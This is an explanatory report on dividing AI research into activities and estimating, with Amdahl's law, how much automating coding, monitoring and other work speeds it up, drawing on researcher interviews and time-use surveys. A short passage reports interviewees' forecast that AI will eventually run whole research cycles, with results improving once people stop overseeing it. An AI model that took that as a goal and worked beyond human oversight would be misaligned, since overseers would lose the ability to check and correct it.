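# How AI researchers' work divides into activities, and how much faster research gets when some are automated

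## The activities of AI research and how automating some of them changes its speed

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training, testing and improving AI systems, including work on their safety. Researchers have begun to hand parts of this work over to AI systems, above all writing software. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of the new code at Google. This doesn't mean research is twice as fast, because writing code takes up only part of a researcher's day, and the other work takes as long as before unless AI helps with it too.

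People often confuse three quantities when discussing the automation of AI research. The share of work that AI does is a fraction of lines of code, tasks or hours. The researcher speedup is how many times faster a researcher or group completes the same work with AI than without it. The pace of AI progress is how fast AI systems improve, which depends on computing power as well as researchers' work. AI could write nearly all the code in a laboratory even if the researchers there worked less than twice as fast as they would without it and the systems they build improved only slightly faster.

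### One small project from idea to result

Suppose a researcher wants a language model to read long documents using less computation. Most language models contain a component called attention, which relates each word of a text to the other words, so the computation it needs grows steeply as texts get longer. Sparse attention is a family of methods that compare each word with only some of the others. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, one of whom had spent at least a month trying out variants of sparse attention. This project is made up, but many of its details come from those interviews.

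The researcher starts by reading papers on sparse attention and code that other groups have released, partly to check that nobody has already tried the idea. Ideation and planning happen alongside the reading. They range from broad decisions, such as whether long documents are worth a month's work, to narrow ones, such as how to design an experiment that will show whether the shortcut saves memory without making the model's answers less accurate.

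Coding and debugging come next. The researcher takes an existing model, replaces its attention component, and writes scripts that retrain the model briefly and score it. The first version crashes. The second runs but produces nonsense, which is harder to diagnose because no error message points to the cause. Researchers commonly find the fault by stripping the set-up down to a single machine and a model known to work, then adding the new parts back one at a time. One of Owen's interviewees expected about five rounds of this for a fairly complex method.

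Running and monitoring experiments means reserving processors on a shared cluster, submitting jobs, and watching for any that stop overnight because a machine failed. This hardly counts as a separate activity on small projects, but it takes substantial work on large ones. One interviewee kept a big spreadsheet just to plan when each experiment would run.

Analysis begins once the scores arrive. Suppose the modified model answers 50% of the test questions correctly, while the original answered 70%. The drop may or may not mean the idea is bad. The researcher reads through the wrong answers, notices that most of them concern facts from the first page, and suspects that the shortcut drops the beginning of each document. To test this new hypothesis, the researcher returns to planning, coding and another run.

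Throughout a project, researchers also spend time between other tasks on coordination. They answer questions that are holding up colleagues, ask another group for data its paper left out, decide who gets the processors next week, and finally write up the result.

The six activities are ideation and planning, coding and debugging, running and monitoring experiments, analysis, reading, and coordination. They roughly follow the workflow that Owen drew from his interviews. Each activity consists of many tasks. For example, fixing a crash in a retraining script is a task within coding and debugging.

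### Why economists count tasks

A forecast that AI will "automate the researcher" treats all six activities as a single unit. Economists who study automation have mostly stopped treating jobs this way. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) describes older models in which a new technology made some group of workers, skilled or unskilled, more productive at all their tasks. Newer models start from the tasks that a product requires. A smartphone needs design, chip manufacture, assembly, quality control, inventory management and marketing, and firms assign each task to some kind of worker, to machines, or to both. A new machine changes the assignment of a few tasks and leaves the others as they were, so the work within an occupation changes even though its name stays the same.

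Dividing work into tasks also helps distinguish technologies that otherwise seem similar. A better drill makes a worker more productive only at drilling, and the worker still does the drilling. A welding robot does the welding in the worker's place. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the drill has fairly small effects on wages and inequality, while the robot can lower the wages of the workers it displaces even where the productivity gain is limited. They distinguish both from technologies that create new tasks for people, as computers did with programming.

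In research, the robot corresponds to full automation, in which AI does a task without human labour. The drill corresponds to partial automation, in which AI does part of a task or makes the person faster at it. Owen mentions a third form from the economic literature, deskilling, in which technology lowers the skill a task requires. Deskilling affects who can do research more than how fast a given researcher works.

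Whether a task is fully or partially automated depends on how much human time it still takes, and AI's share of the visible output can be a poor guide to that. If AI writes every line of a script that used to take a researcher six hours, and the researcher then spends two hours checking it, the task is three times faster but only partially automated. Four of Owen's interviewees brought up reliability, and all four raised the problem that checking unreliable AI's work can use up the time it saved.

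### Amdahl's law

The rule for combining the activities comes from computer engineering. In the 1960s, Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, disagreed with engineers who expected the next big gains to come from connecting many processors to work on a problem together. Amdahl (1967) pointed out that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went on "data management housekeeping", that this fraction had barely moved in ten years, and that the housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so additional processors couldn't share it. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Even then, the whole would run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors handled everything else.

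His paper contains no equations, but the reasoning can be reconstructed. If the 40% were halved, it would take a fifth of the original running time. Even if all other work took no time, the machine would still need that fifth, so it could be at most five times as fast.

For research with several activities, call the total working time before automation T. Activity number i takes a share sᵢ of it, and the shares add up to 1. If AI makes that activity aᵢ times faster, its time falls from sᵢ × T to sᵢ × T ÷ aᵢ. (An activity that AI doesn't touch has aᵢ = 1.) The new total is the sum of these reduced times, and the speedup is the old total divided by the new one. T cancels, which leaves

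speedup = 1 ÷ (s₁/a₁ + s₂/a₂ + … + sₙ/aₙ)

or, in words, one divided by the sum of each activity's time share over that activity's own speedup. Full automation of an activity makes its aᵢ infinite and its term vanishes. The speedup ceiling follows directly: if the automated activities take no time at all, the speedup is one divided by the time share of what remains.

### An invented working week

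The following example uses invented time shares to show the arithmetic. A researcher works 40 hours, of which coding and debugging take 45%. The columns to the right show how many hours the same work takes after each of three improvements.

| Activity | Time share | Hours before AI | Coding 10× faster | Coding at no cost | Coding and monitoring both 10× faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and debugging | 45% | 18.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
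| Running and monitoring | 15% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Analysis | 15% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Coordination | 10% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ideation and planning | 8% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Reading | 7% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Total hours | 100% | 40.0 | 23.8 | 22.0 | 18.4 |
| Researcher speedup | | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.8× | 2.2× |

If coding were ten times faster, the formula gives an overall speedup of 1 ÷ (0.45/10 + 0.55) = 1 ÷ 0.595, or about 1.7. If coding took no time, the speedup would be 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, the most that speeding up coding alone can achieve. Eliminating the coding time that remains after the tenfold improvement might take years of engineering and would save this researcher 1.8 hours a week.

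Making monitoring ten times faster, with coding left as it was, would speed up research by a factor of about 1.16. But once coding is ten times faster, the six hours of monitoring make up a quarter of the 23.8 hours of work that remain, up from 15% of the original week, and making monitoring ten times faster multiplies the speed by another 1.29. Automating an activity therefore speeds up research more when the other activities take less time. For the same reason, the activities that AI can't do come to fill the week, and researchers disagree about how much such small remaining tasks would limit the speed of research.

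Amdahl's arithmetic gives similar results for actual computing. *AI Tax* (2020), a study of data-center applications, examined a program in which AI computations made up 42% of one processing stage and supporting code the rest. According to the study, hardware that ran the AI part eight times faster would make the stage 1.59 times as fast, and hardware that ran it sixteen times faster would raise that only to 1.66. In another stage, a sixteenfold acceleration of the AI part would make the stage 5.6 times as fast, mostly because AI made up 88% of the work.

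The invented week also shows how much the three quantities can differ. When coding takes no time, AI does 45% of the original work and the researcher is 1.8 times as fast. For the pace of AI progress, Kwa (2026) cites a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of R&D grows with researcher speedup to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, R&D would be about 1.4 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, but any rule in which computing power matters will give a figure below 1.8.

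### Why averaging the speedups goes wrong

The table shows that the five activities AI hasn't touched take 22 hours of the old 40-hour week, so making coding ten times faster less than doubles the speed of research. Weighting each activity's speedup by its time share and adding up gives 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 1, or about 5, but a fivefold speedup would fit the whole week's work into eight hours, less than those five activities take. This average would be right only if the researcher needed 180 hours' worth of code from the 18 hours of coding, rather than 18 hours' worth.

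Averaging the speedups does work if they are weighted by hours from a week in which the researcher already used AI. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, at four times the old speed, and four hours in meetings. The average is 2.5, which is correct because the day contains 16 hours of old-style coding and 4 hours of meetings, or 20 hours of work done in 8. If the researcher had instead split the day evenly before using AI, the correct speedup would be 1.6. Averaging also works for the invented week. After automation, coding takes 1.8 of 23.8 hours, or 7.6%, and an average with that weight gives 1.7 again.

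So an activity's share of research time is of little use unless we know whether it was measured before or after AI arrived. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) treats this as a problem that economists solved long ago for prices. When a good gets cheaper, the buyer's gain depends on how their spending shifts in response. In research, the time an activity takes plays the role of the price, and coding now takes much less time.

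### What must hold for the formula to be right

Amdahl's law is exact arithmetic about a fixed body of work. Applied to research, it needs four assumptions, and none of them holds exactly.

Amdahl's original formula assumes a fixed split between the parts of a job, as *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) notes, but researchers have good reason to write more code when it becomes easier to produce, which changes the split. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. People do such work because it now takes almost no effort. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call these "Cadillac tasks" because the speedup on them is enormous but the gain in value is much smaller. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to work with AI agents, describes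 a more useful shift, in which people use the agents to get through more routine problems in the same time.

Researchers may change their mix of tasks when AI speeds some of them up. METR (2026) finds that, under some simplifying assumptions, the resulting gain in value lies between the speedup on the old tasks and the speedup on the new ones. Amdahl's law, applied to time shares from before AI, gives the speedup on the old tasks, which is the lower bound. Researchers who can shift towards work that now takes less time therefore gain more than the formula gives. New chores lower the gain, and Chan and colleagues think one of them, checking AI-run experiments, may take up more of people's time.

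How far above the floor the truth lies depends on whether extra code can stand in for the rest of research. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs are useless without each other, like left and right shoes, and rises as one can replace the other. Kwa gives a formula for a researcher who divides time optimally between coding, with time share β and speedup g, and everything else, with elasticity σ:

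speedup = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

This formula is Amdahl's law when the elasticity σ is 0 and becomes the time-share average when σ is 2. If coding takes 45% of research time and becomes ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of 1.7 at σ = 0, 2.1 at σ = 0.5, about 2.8 as σ approaches 1, and 5 at σ = 2. The time-share average therefore applies only if much more code can quite easily make up for a shortage of thinking and analysis.

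The available estimates don't settle the matter. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) reports an elasticity of 0.25 between AI-generated code and human review, which is close to the shoe example. Kwa infers an elasticity of at least 0.5 between coding and the rest of research from the growth of code output at the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that people there divide their time well and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. Amdahl's figure seems a sensible starting point, though it is probably somewhat low.

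The formula also assumes that activities follow one another without overlap. Owen's interviewees described constant movement back and forth, and a researcher can read papers while a model trains. Where activities already overlap, speeding up one of them shortens the project by less than the formula gives, and where AI allows new overlap, the project shortens by more. METR found a hint that new overlap helps among seven of its own technical staff. The person with the largest time savings on AI-assisted tasks averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5, although METR could not show that the parallel agents caused the savings. The formula also counts only working hours, so it leaves out time spent waiting for an experiment.

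The formula also assumes that the hours an activity takes measure its importance. If ideation took no time, the hypothetical researcher would save 8% of the week, a speedup of 1.09. But six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed how much depends on planning and choosing hypotheses, which take little time. If half of all projects fail because somebody picked a poor question, an AI that always picked good ones would double the number of useful results and save hardly any hours. The formula's result is therefore too low when AI improves a brief activity that the whole project depends on. It can also be too high, because the hours AI saves may come from work that mattered little. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* describes a hypothetical developer who uses AI for ten changes to a shared codebase in a day, nine of them small edits to documentation and one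 a critical change to infrastructure.

The quality of the work also has to stay the same. Hidden errors in AI-written code lower the real speedup, because researchers then spend the hours saved on coding on extra analysis, whereas more careful experiments in the same time would raise it. The errors can be hard to trace. One of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an AI agent to implement a method from a paper and being told that it had failed. The researcher would still have to find out whether the problem was the method or the agent's code.

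## What AI researchers said in the interviews of 2024 and 2025

To apply Amdahl's law, we need to know how researchers divide their hours among activities and which of those activities AI can take over. The simplest way to find out is to ask the researchers. Earlier surveys had asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do their whole job, and the answers ranged from a few years to centuries. Owen wanted to know why they disagreed so widely, so in 2024 he asked eight AI researchers to describe their work in detail. He did the study for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and the UK's AI Safety Institute paid for it.

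### Eight one-hour interviews

Owen found participants through recent publications, professional contacts and referrals, and invited them directly, looking for researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences or had similar experience. Four of the eight participants had helped develop large language models, either at the companies that build the most capable ones or on leading open-source models. Three of them had worked mainly on training and one on evaluating finished models. The other four studied model architectures and algorithms, ways to improve a model after its main training, or interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

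Three participants worked, or had recently worked, at large industrial laboratories. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Six mostly did their own technical work, and two mostly managed other people.

The interviews were semi-structured, so Owen had a fixed list of topics but could follow up on whatever came up. He asked each participant to describe a typical day, then asked whether any of their tasks were especially suited or unsuited to automation over the next five years, and why. In the longest part, which took 20 to 40 minutes, participants discussed two example tests for AI agents. They criticised the tests and estimated how much of their time they would save if an AI could do tasks like the ones in them.

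Owen then used thematic analysis. He noted themes that recurred in the answers to each question, recorded which participants had raised them, and reviewed the material again to include the follow-up questions. Counts like "six of eight" come from this process. They show that several people in a fairly varied group held a view, but they are weak evidence of how common the view was among AI researchers generally. Owen's interview guide has no question asking participants to rate each kind of work on a scale, so the ratings in the next table are his own reading of eight conversations.

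### Which subtasks looked easiest to automate

Owen divided four of the six activities into eight subtasks.

| Activity | Subtask | Automation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation and planning | High-level planning | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| | Detailed planning | Unclear | Participants disagreed about how formulaic it is |
| Coding and debugging | Prototype engineering | Easier | Coding assistants seemed likely to keep improving |
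| | Performance engineering | Unclear | AI had shown no clear progress, and opinions on its reasoning and reliability were mixed |
| | Debugging | Easier | Fixing even simple errors helps, and people can check a fix easily |
| Running and monitoring | Organising distributed training | Unclear | AI's training data lack many of the details |
| | Monitoring training runs | Easier | Often repetitive, though it may need high reliability |
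| Analysis | Analysing results | Harder | Needs deep reasoning in new situations, and high reliability |

High-level planning means choosing a research direction and thinking of ways to improve a system. Detailed planning turns that direction into particular experiments. One participant described designing an experiment whose result would decide between two hypotheses. Researchers already delegate some detailed planning, as when a student carries out a supervisor's project idea. Detailed planning can therefore be separated from choosing a direction, though participants didn't agree on whether that makes it easy for AI.

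Prototype engineering produces the first working version of an experiment. One participant would start from a very simple baseline and add complexity gradually. Another would take some odd behaviour of a large model and try to reproduce it in the smallest possible example. Performance engineering makes working code run faster or use less memory. The second participant found this much more involved than quick experimentation, because it requires repeatedly timing the code, finding the slow part and changing the algorithm. Another had to work out the undocumented design of AI chips to write fast code for them. Both subtasks are "coding", so a claim that AI can do most of a laboratory's coding could be true of its prototypes but not of the code that trains its largest models.

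Debugging got a favourable rating largely because a researcher can check the result. If the program used to crash and now runs, the fix has probably worked, so an assistant that is often wrong can still be useful. But six participants stressed that bugs vary greatly in difficulty, and three thought that errors with an explicit message might be easier to fix than unwanted behaviour that produces no message.

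Organising distributed training means spreading a training job over many machines, allocating computing power, writing the scripts that submit the jobs, and tracing network and hardware faults. A participant who did a lot of this pointed out that hardly any of it would appear in a research paper, so a language model can't easily learn it. Monitoring is more repetitive. One participant called it "babysitting training runs" and suggested it as a good target for automation because it takes so much labour.

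Owen rated only two subtasks, analysis and high-level planning, as harder to automate. Mistakes in analysis are also serious, because the researcher's interpretation of the results determines what they try next.

Reading and coordination have no rating, although seven participants mentioned studying other people's work and six discussed communication. One of them said that few projects try to build an automated manager. The missing ratings matter because reading and coordination take 17% of the hours in the invented working week above. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research would be at most about 5.9 times faster.

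Participants named five weaknesses that AI would have to overcome, and Owen recorded whether they expected substantial improvement within five years. Four people named reliability, and two of them expected it to improve substantially. Four also named open-ended planning, such as an agent working out how to raise a model's test score from 75% to 80% when given only that goal, and two of them expected substantial improvement. Three named reasoning over long contexts, such as a whole code repository, and one of them expected substantial improvement. Two named deep reasoning and two named novelty, and none of them expected much improvement in the weakness they had named. Of the five, deep reasoning and novelty matter most for choosing ideas and interpreting results, which is why all eight participants thought coding and debugging would be easier for AI.

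### Ideas are quick and engineering is slow

Planning and choosing hypotheses take little time, but Owen couldn't give a figure because planning overlaps with reading and designing experiments. All eight interviewees said engineering and debugging were important and time-consuming.

AI seemed likely to take over researchers' most time-consuming activities first, which made a large speedup more plausible. The remaining hours would contain most of the decisions that determine whether a project was worth doing.

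Owen reports that more senior participants spent less time on engineering as they moved into managing other researchers. In his summary of the study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), he emphasizes that engineering remained a core part of everyone's work even as they took on more planning and management. These statements can both be true if the first is about a person's own hours and the second includes the work they are responsible for. One participant thought that people in AI who aren't doing engineering are almost always managing people who are.

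Seniority therefore affects how much faster a group can work. Suppose a team has four people who each spend 60% of their hours coding and a manager who spends none. If coding took no time, each of the four could work 2.5 times as fast. But coding makes up only 48% of the team's total hours, so the team as a whole could work at most about 1.9 times as fast. To keep the other four busy, the manager would have to direct 2.5 times as many projects in the same week.

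The division of work also varied with the size of the experiments. Only two participants described running experiments as several distinct tasks, and for both it was a significant part of the job. A single breakdown of AI researchers' time would therefore be inaccurate for a graduate student with one machine, an engineer on a large training run, or both.

### Turning the time estimates into speedups

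The two example tests gave participants something concrete to estimate. In the first, an AI agent has to do the engineering of the sparse-attention project above, starting from a language model's code and trained weights. In the second, the agent has to repair a fault in how a program handles operations that are supposed to run at the same time. The program uses CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips.

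Five of the eight researchers thought that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments like the first would significantly accelerate AI R&D. One estimated that "60% of my time would be automated". Six thought that an agent able to debug would also significantly accelerate AI R&D, though most were reluctant to give a number. One estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, if everything after the first failure counts as debugging.

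The sceptics thought the tests were too easy. One said that well-defined implementation took "hours or days in a multi-month project", and thought it would be far more useful for AI to find faults in code that runs without errors but produces mathematically wrong results.

Another participant expected a productivity gain of at most 20–50% as long as AI only helps a person who is still doing the work, and called even that optimistic.

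The next table converts these statements into speedups. The third and fourth rows need an assumption about the rest of the researcher's time.

| Statement | Share of working hours saved | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that pass the tests might automate half of researchers' hours | 50% | 2.0× |
| 60% of one participant's time | 60% | 2.5× |
| 70% of coding time goes on debugging | 31.5%, if coding takes 45% of the week | 1.5× |
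| Hours or days in a multi-month project | 5%, if it is three working days out of sixty | 1.05× |
| Productivity gain of 20–50% at most | 17–33% | 1.2–1.5× |

The first four rows give upper limits on the speedup. In the last row, the participant estimated the productivity gain directly, and the share of hours is calculated from that estimate. Someone who is 50% more productive does the same work in two thirds of the time.

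Owen asked what would follow if AI could do such tasks on its own, so the ceilings are not forecasts. According to his summary, six of the eight participants doubted that AI would reach that level in the near future. For the five years to 2029, two expected AI to be useful mainly for routine software work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The remaining two expected agents to write the code and run the experiments from a description in ordinary language, and one of them thought the model might also manage the next training run.

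Reaching a ceiling also requires that the automated work take up none of a person's time. Suppose the participant who estimated 60% still needed a quarter of those hours to describe the experiments and check the results. The speedup would then be 1 ÷ (0.40 + 0.15), or about 1.8 instead of 2.5.

Participants gave these estimates from memory during an interview, and Owen calls them approximate and speculative and suggests recording researchers' screens instead. The 60% figure came from the participant who had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, so the test matched that person's work unusually well. Another participant warned that the effect could differ greatly between research tasks, and that the overall impact might be larger or smaller than one would infer from the hours.

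Three participants also raised the cost of computing power. If agents need a lot of it, a laboratory might prefer to use it for experiments and larger models. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews about a more extreme case, a company staffed by AI copies of its employees that think 30 times as fast as the originals.

Five of Owen's eight participants would rather measure how much AI tools speed up researchers than test agents working alone. This makes sense if AI mostly assists people, as most of them expected. But the participant who set the 20–50% bound, which applied only to partial automation, thought that agents' ability to work alone might determine whether a sudden, large acceleration happens.

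### Whether researchers need to write the code themselves

Two participants objected to counting all coding hours as hours that AI could save. Even if an agent has implemented an experiment perfectly, a researcher may need to go through its details to understand the result and think of the next hypothesis. One of the two, who had also thought the sparse-attention test too easy, argued that in work nobody has done before, "writing it out yourself and seeing all the decisions you have to make" is part of the research. Keeping track of those decisions helps when something later goes wrong.

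In the sparse-attention project described earlier, the researcher had to guess that the shortcut dropped the beginning of each document. Someone who had written the shortcut would probably think of this quickly, because they would have had to decide which words to keep, but someone who received finished code might not know there had been a decision.

If the objection is right, some of the hours that a time-use study would record as coding are really spent on analysis and planning, and researchers would still need those hours after coding was automated. In the invented week, eliminating the 18 hours of coding gives a speedup of 1.8. If a third of those hours went into understanding that the researcher has to gain anyway, 6 of them are still needed, the week's work takes 28 hours, and the speedup is only about 1.4.

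Experiments with programmers give the objection some support. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found, in an online study of people building websites, that coding agents made users' first version more accurate but harmed their understanding of the code. The agents didn't improve accuracy when users had to extend the code, but users still preferred them. Novices with agents submitted code as accurate as experts' code but understood it less well. Qiao and Haque (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, had 15 graduate students add features to unfamiliar software with and without an AI assistant, and found that completing the task didn't reliably show that a student understood the code. Their study was small, and its estimates for particular kinds of understanding weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

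The objection can be taken too far. Senior researchers already direct projects whose code other people wrote, and some of them choose good experiments. However, they can question the person who wrote the code, and one of Owen's participants thought AI explained its code less well than a human engineer would. People can also come to understand code without typing it out. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of the practitioners surveyed named reduced understanding of generated code as a challenge. But 19 of the 20 people interviewed for the same study made sure they understood unfamiliar work before delegating it, and 15 of those 19 did so by asking AI for explanations.

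The experiments tested ordinary programming, where somebody already knows what the software should do. The objection is strongest when nobody knows that yet, and the evidence for those cases is mostly researchers' own accounts of how they work. I expect the objection to noticeably lower the maximum speedup for exploratory projects and to matter much less when someone only wants to rerun a standard method.

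Chan and colleagues worry about the same loss for a different reason. Researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to spot an AI's errors. The checking left to them would then get harder as they automate more. But Chan and colleagues also draw a comparison with programmers, who gave up writing in assembly, the language closest to the machine's own instructions, and can now write more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended.

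### Twenty-five interviews a year later

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and universities including Princeton, Stanford and UC Berkeley. Nine were academics, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

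The 14 core questions covered how AI would accelerate AI R&D, what companies would do with systems that could do research, and the risks. Interviewees didn't have to describe a working day, so the interviews contain no new data on the share of time each activity takes. They are more useful for judging the order in which AI might take over the activities. The interviewees weren't chosen at random, and people with contrarian views were deliberately included. One person sorted the answers into categories, and no one else checked the sorting.

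Interviewees expected AI agents to get better at coding and mathematics first and at AI development later, and to move gradually from being assistants to working on their own. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Many called the missing ability creativity or research taste, another name for research judgment.

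Two interviewees argued that AI can already produce large numbers of ideas, and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and even people with decades of experience struggle to recognise those few in advance. Field adds that more training might not fix this, because an AI system can learn from whether code runs but has no similarly clear signal for which hypotheses will prove fruitful. Owen's participants had likewise thought debugging would be easier to automate because its results are easy to verify.

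One interviewee, a professor, argued instead that with enough computing power, AI could do the work of a PhD student by searching through the many choices that go into training a model and keeping whatever improved the results. This would replace some research judgment with experiments. It would also require far more computing power for experiments, which came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews.

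Field combines the answers into three successive phases. In the first, coding assistants keep improving but still need human oversight. In the second, people set the high-level goals while AI makes design decisions and poses research problems. In the third, AI carries out complete research cycles, and results improve when people stop overseeing it. In Owen's terms, AI does the detailed planning in the second phase and people do the high-level planning, which settles one of the subtasks he had rated as unclear.

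Of the 21 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers. The others expected obstacles, such as a need for breakthroughs in memory, creativity or the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought the path was clear, while academics were more divided. Interviewees attributed the difference partly to what company researchers had seen first-hand and partly to who chooses to work at those companies. AI companies also have an incentive to exaggerate. Their researchers' views are informative, but the views of seven people who work in the same few places are not fully independent.

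Comparing the 12 of 21 with the two of Owen's eight who were extremely optimistic would be misleading, because Owen asked about people's own work over five years, while Field's question had no deadline and went to a different mix of people. The topics they disagreed about are better evidence of what had changed. In 2024 most participants doubted that an agent would soon implement a well-defined experiment without help. In 2025 the interviewees mostly took further progress in coding for granted and argued about whether AI would also learn to choose what to work on.

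### How the predictions of 2024 have held up

The prediction that AI would mainly assist researchers until 2029 now looks wrong for engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company moved from chatbots, whose short code snippets people copied into their own files, to agents that could write and edit code on their own by 2025–2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without human help. The two optimists had expected agents to write code and run experiments from a description, and agents did this well before the date they had predicted.

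The upper bound of 20–50% on the gain from assistance came into question even sooner. In August 2025, a year after the interviews, Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers, who reported using its AI system, Claude, in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive, the top of that range. These are employees' own estimates at a company that sells the product, so they don't refute the bound, but it no longer looks extremely optimistic.

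Owen's ranking of subtasks by difficulty has held up better than the predicted dates. The agents that did all the engineering in the 2026 study still couldn't make substantial progress on the research questions, which fits his view that high-level planning and analysis are among the harder subtasks. But AI can do some narrower planning tasks. Field mentions a set-up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes the code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change, and starts again. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. They also found little data on how well AI helps with monitoring training runs, which Owen had rated among the easier subtasks.

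## How many hours go to each activity: evidence from time-use studies

Owen's interviewees said engineering and debugging took a lot of their time, but they were speaking from memory. No published study appears to have timed researchers at the companies that build the most capable AI models. Chan and colleagues list the software for doing so as something that still needs to be developed.

### The few records of research hours

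The nearest thing to a breakdown is a survey by METR (2026), which asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how they divided their work time among activities. The respondents included 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. METR published their answers about productivity but didn't have the capacity to analyse the time splits. The sample was also far from random, because METR found participants through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded.

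A few academics have logged their hours. Brauer (2021), in *"I'll Finish It This Week" And Other Lies*, collected 559 tasks from two postdocs, four graduate students and two undergraduates, with planned and actual working hours for each. The categories include coding, writing, reading and administration. The log omits meetings and lectures, so it would overstate the share of time spent on everything else. In *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023), students reproducing published experiments on language processing had to record separately the hours they spent reading the paper and setting up its code. Other people had already chosen the question and designed the experiment, so the students' hours would be weak evidence of how long ideation takes.

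*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) gives an approximate breakdown of researcher hours for one whole project, which used AI agents to write multiple-choice exam questions and then evaluated the results. The project took about 80 researcher hours over ten days. Building and operating the software pipeline took 52.5% of those hours, obtaining and formatting data 12.5%, and defining the problem 10%. Because the agents wrote all the exam questions, these percentages cover only the work left for a person.

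### Software developers and data scientists

The best measurements are of software developers. For *The Work Life of Developers*, Meyer, Barton and colleagues installed a monitoring program on the computers of 20 professional developers at four companies, for an average of 11 working days each. Every ten seconds the program logged the active window, or "idle" if the developer hadn't touched the keyboard or mouse. About once an hour a pop-up asked what the developer had been doing, which let the researchers identify some of the idle time as meetings or breaks. Coding took 21.0% of the time, email 14.5%, work-related web browsing 11.4% and planned meetings 6.5%. Using a debugger took 0.4%, but reading code in search of a bug counted as coding. The study predates AI coding assistants, so its figures show how developers divided their time without them.

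*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a survey instead. Of the 6,000 Microsoft developers invited in June and July 2024, 484 reported how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over the last five workdays. Communication and meetings took about 12%, coding new features 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing code 5%. These five largest activities add up to only 43%, and the other 11, each about 5% or less, could hardly fill the rest of the week. The percentages are probably medians, which needn't add up to 100, and the average share of coding may well be higher than 11%. In their ideal week, the developers would spend 20% of their time on coding and 15% on design.

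A much smaller study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), found a very different division of time. Its 21 developers estimated that they spent 29.0% of a typical week writing code, 17.5% in meetings, 13.9% debugging and 10.3% running tests.

Data scientists spend more of their time on work that resembles a researcher's analysis. *Data Scientists in Software Teams* (Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues) surveyed 793 people who did data science at Microsoft, 532 of whom gave their hours by activity. It used a clustering algorithm to sort these 532 into nine groups by how they spent their time. The 33 "data shapers" are probably the group closest to AI researchers. Over half of them had PhDs, and they were more likely than the others to know machine learning. They spent 27.0% of their time preparing data and 25.7% analysing it.

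Wider surveys find that preparing data takes a lot of time, but their estimates differ. Respondents to the *2022 State of Data Science* (2022), a survey of 3,493 people by the data-science software distributor Anaconda, reported spending about 37.75% of their time on data preparation and cleansing. Business Over Broadway (2019) describes a survey in which data professionals spent 23% of their project time cleaning data and 9% putting models into production. Research scientists in that survey spent about 20% on cleaning.

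The table sets these splits against the six activities.

| Study | Sample and method | Coding and debugging | Coordination | Partial matches | No clear match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 20 developers, monitored | 21.4% | 24.4% | Reading: 18.0% (documents and work browsing); planning: 4.8% | Remote desktop 12.0%, other 11.4%, private browsing 5.9% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 484 developers, survey | 20% | 12% | Planning: 6% (system design) | Code review 5% |
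| *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* | 21 developers, survey | 43.0% | 17.5% | Running: 10.3% (software tests) | |
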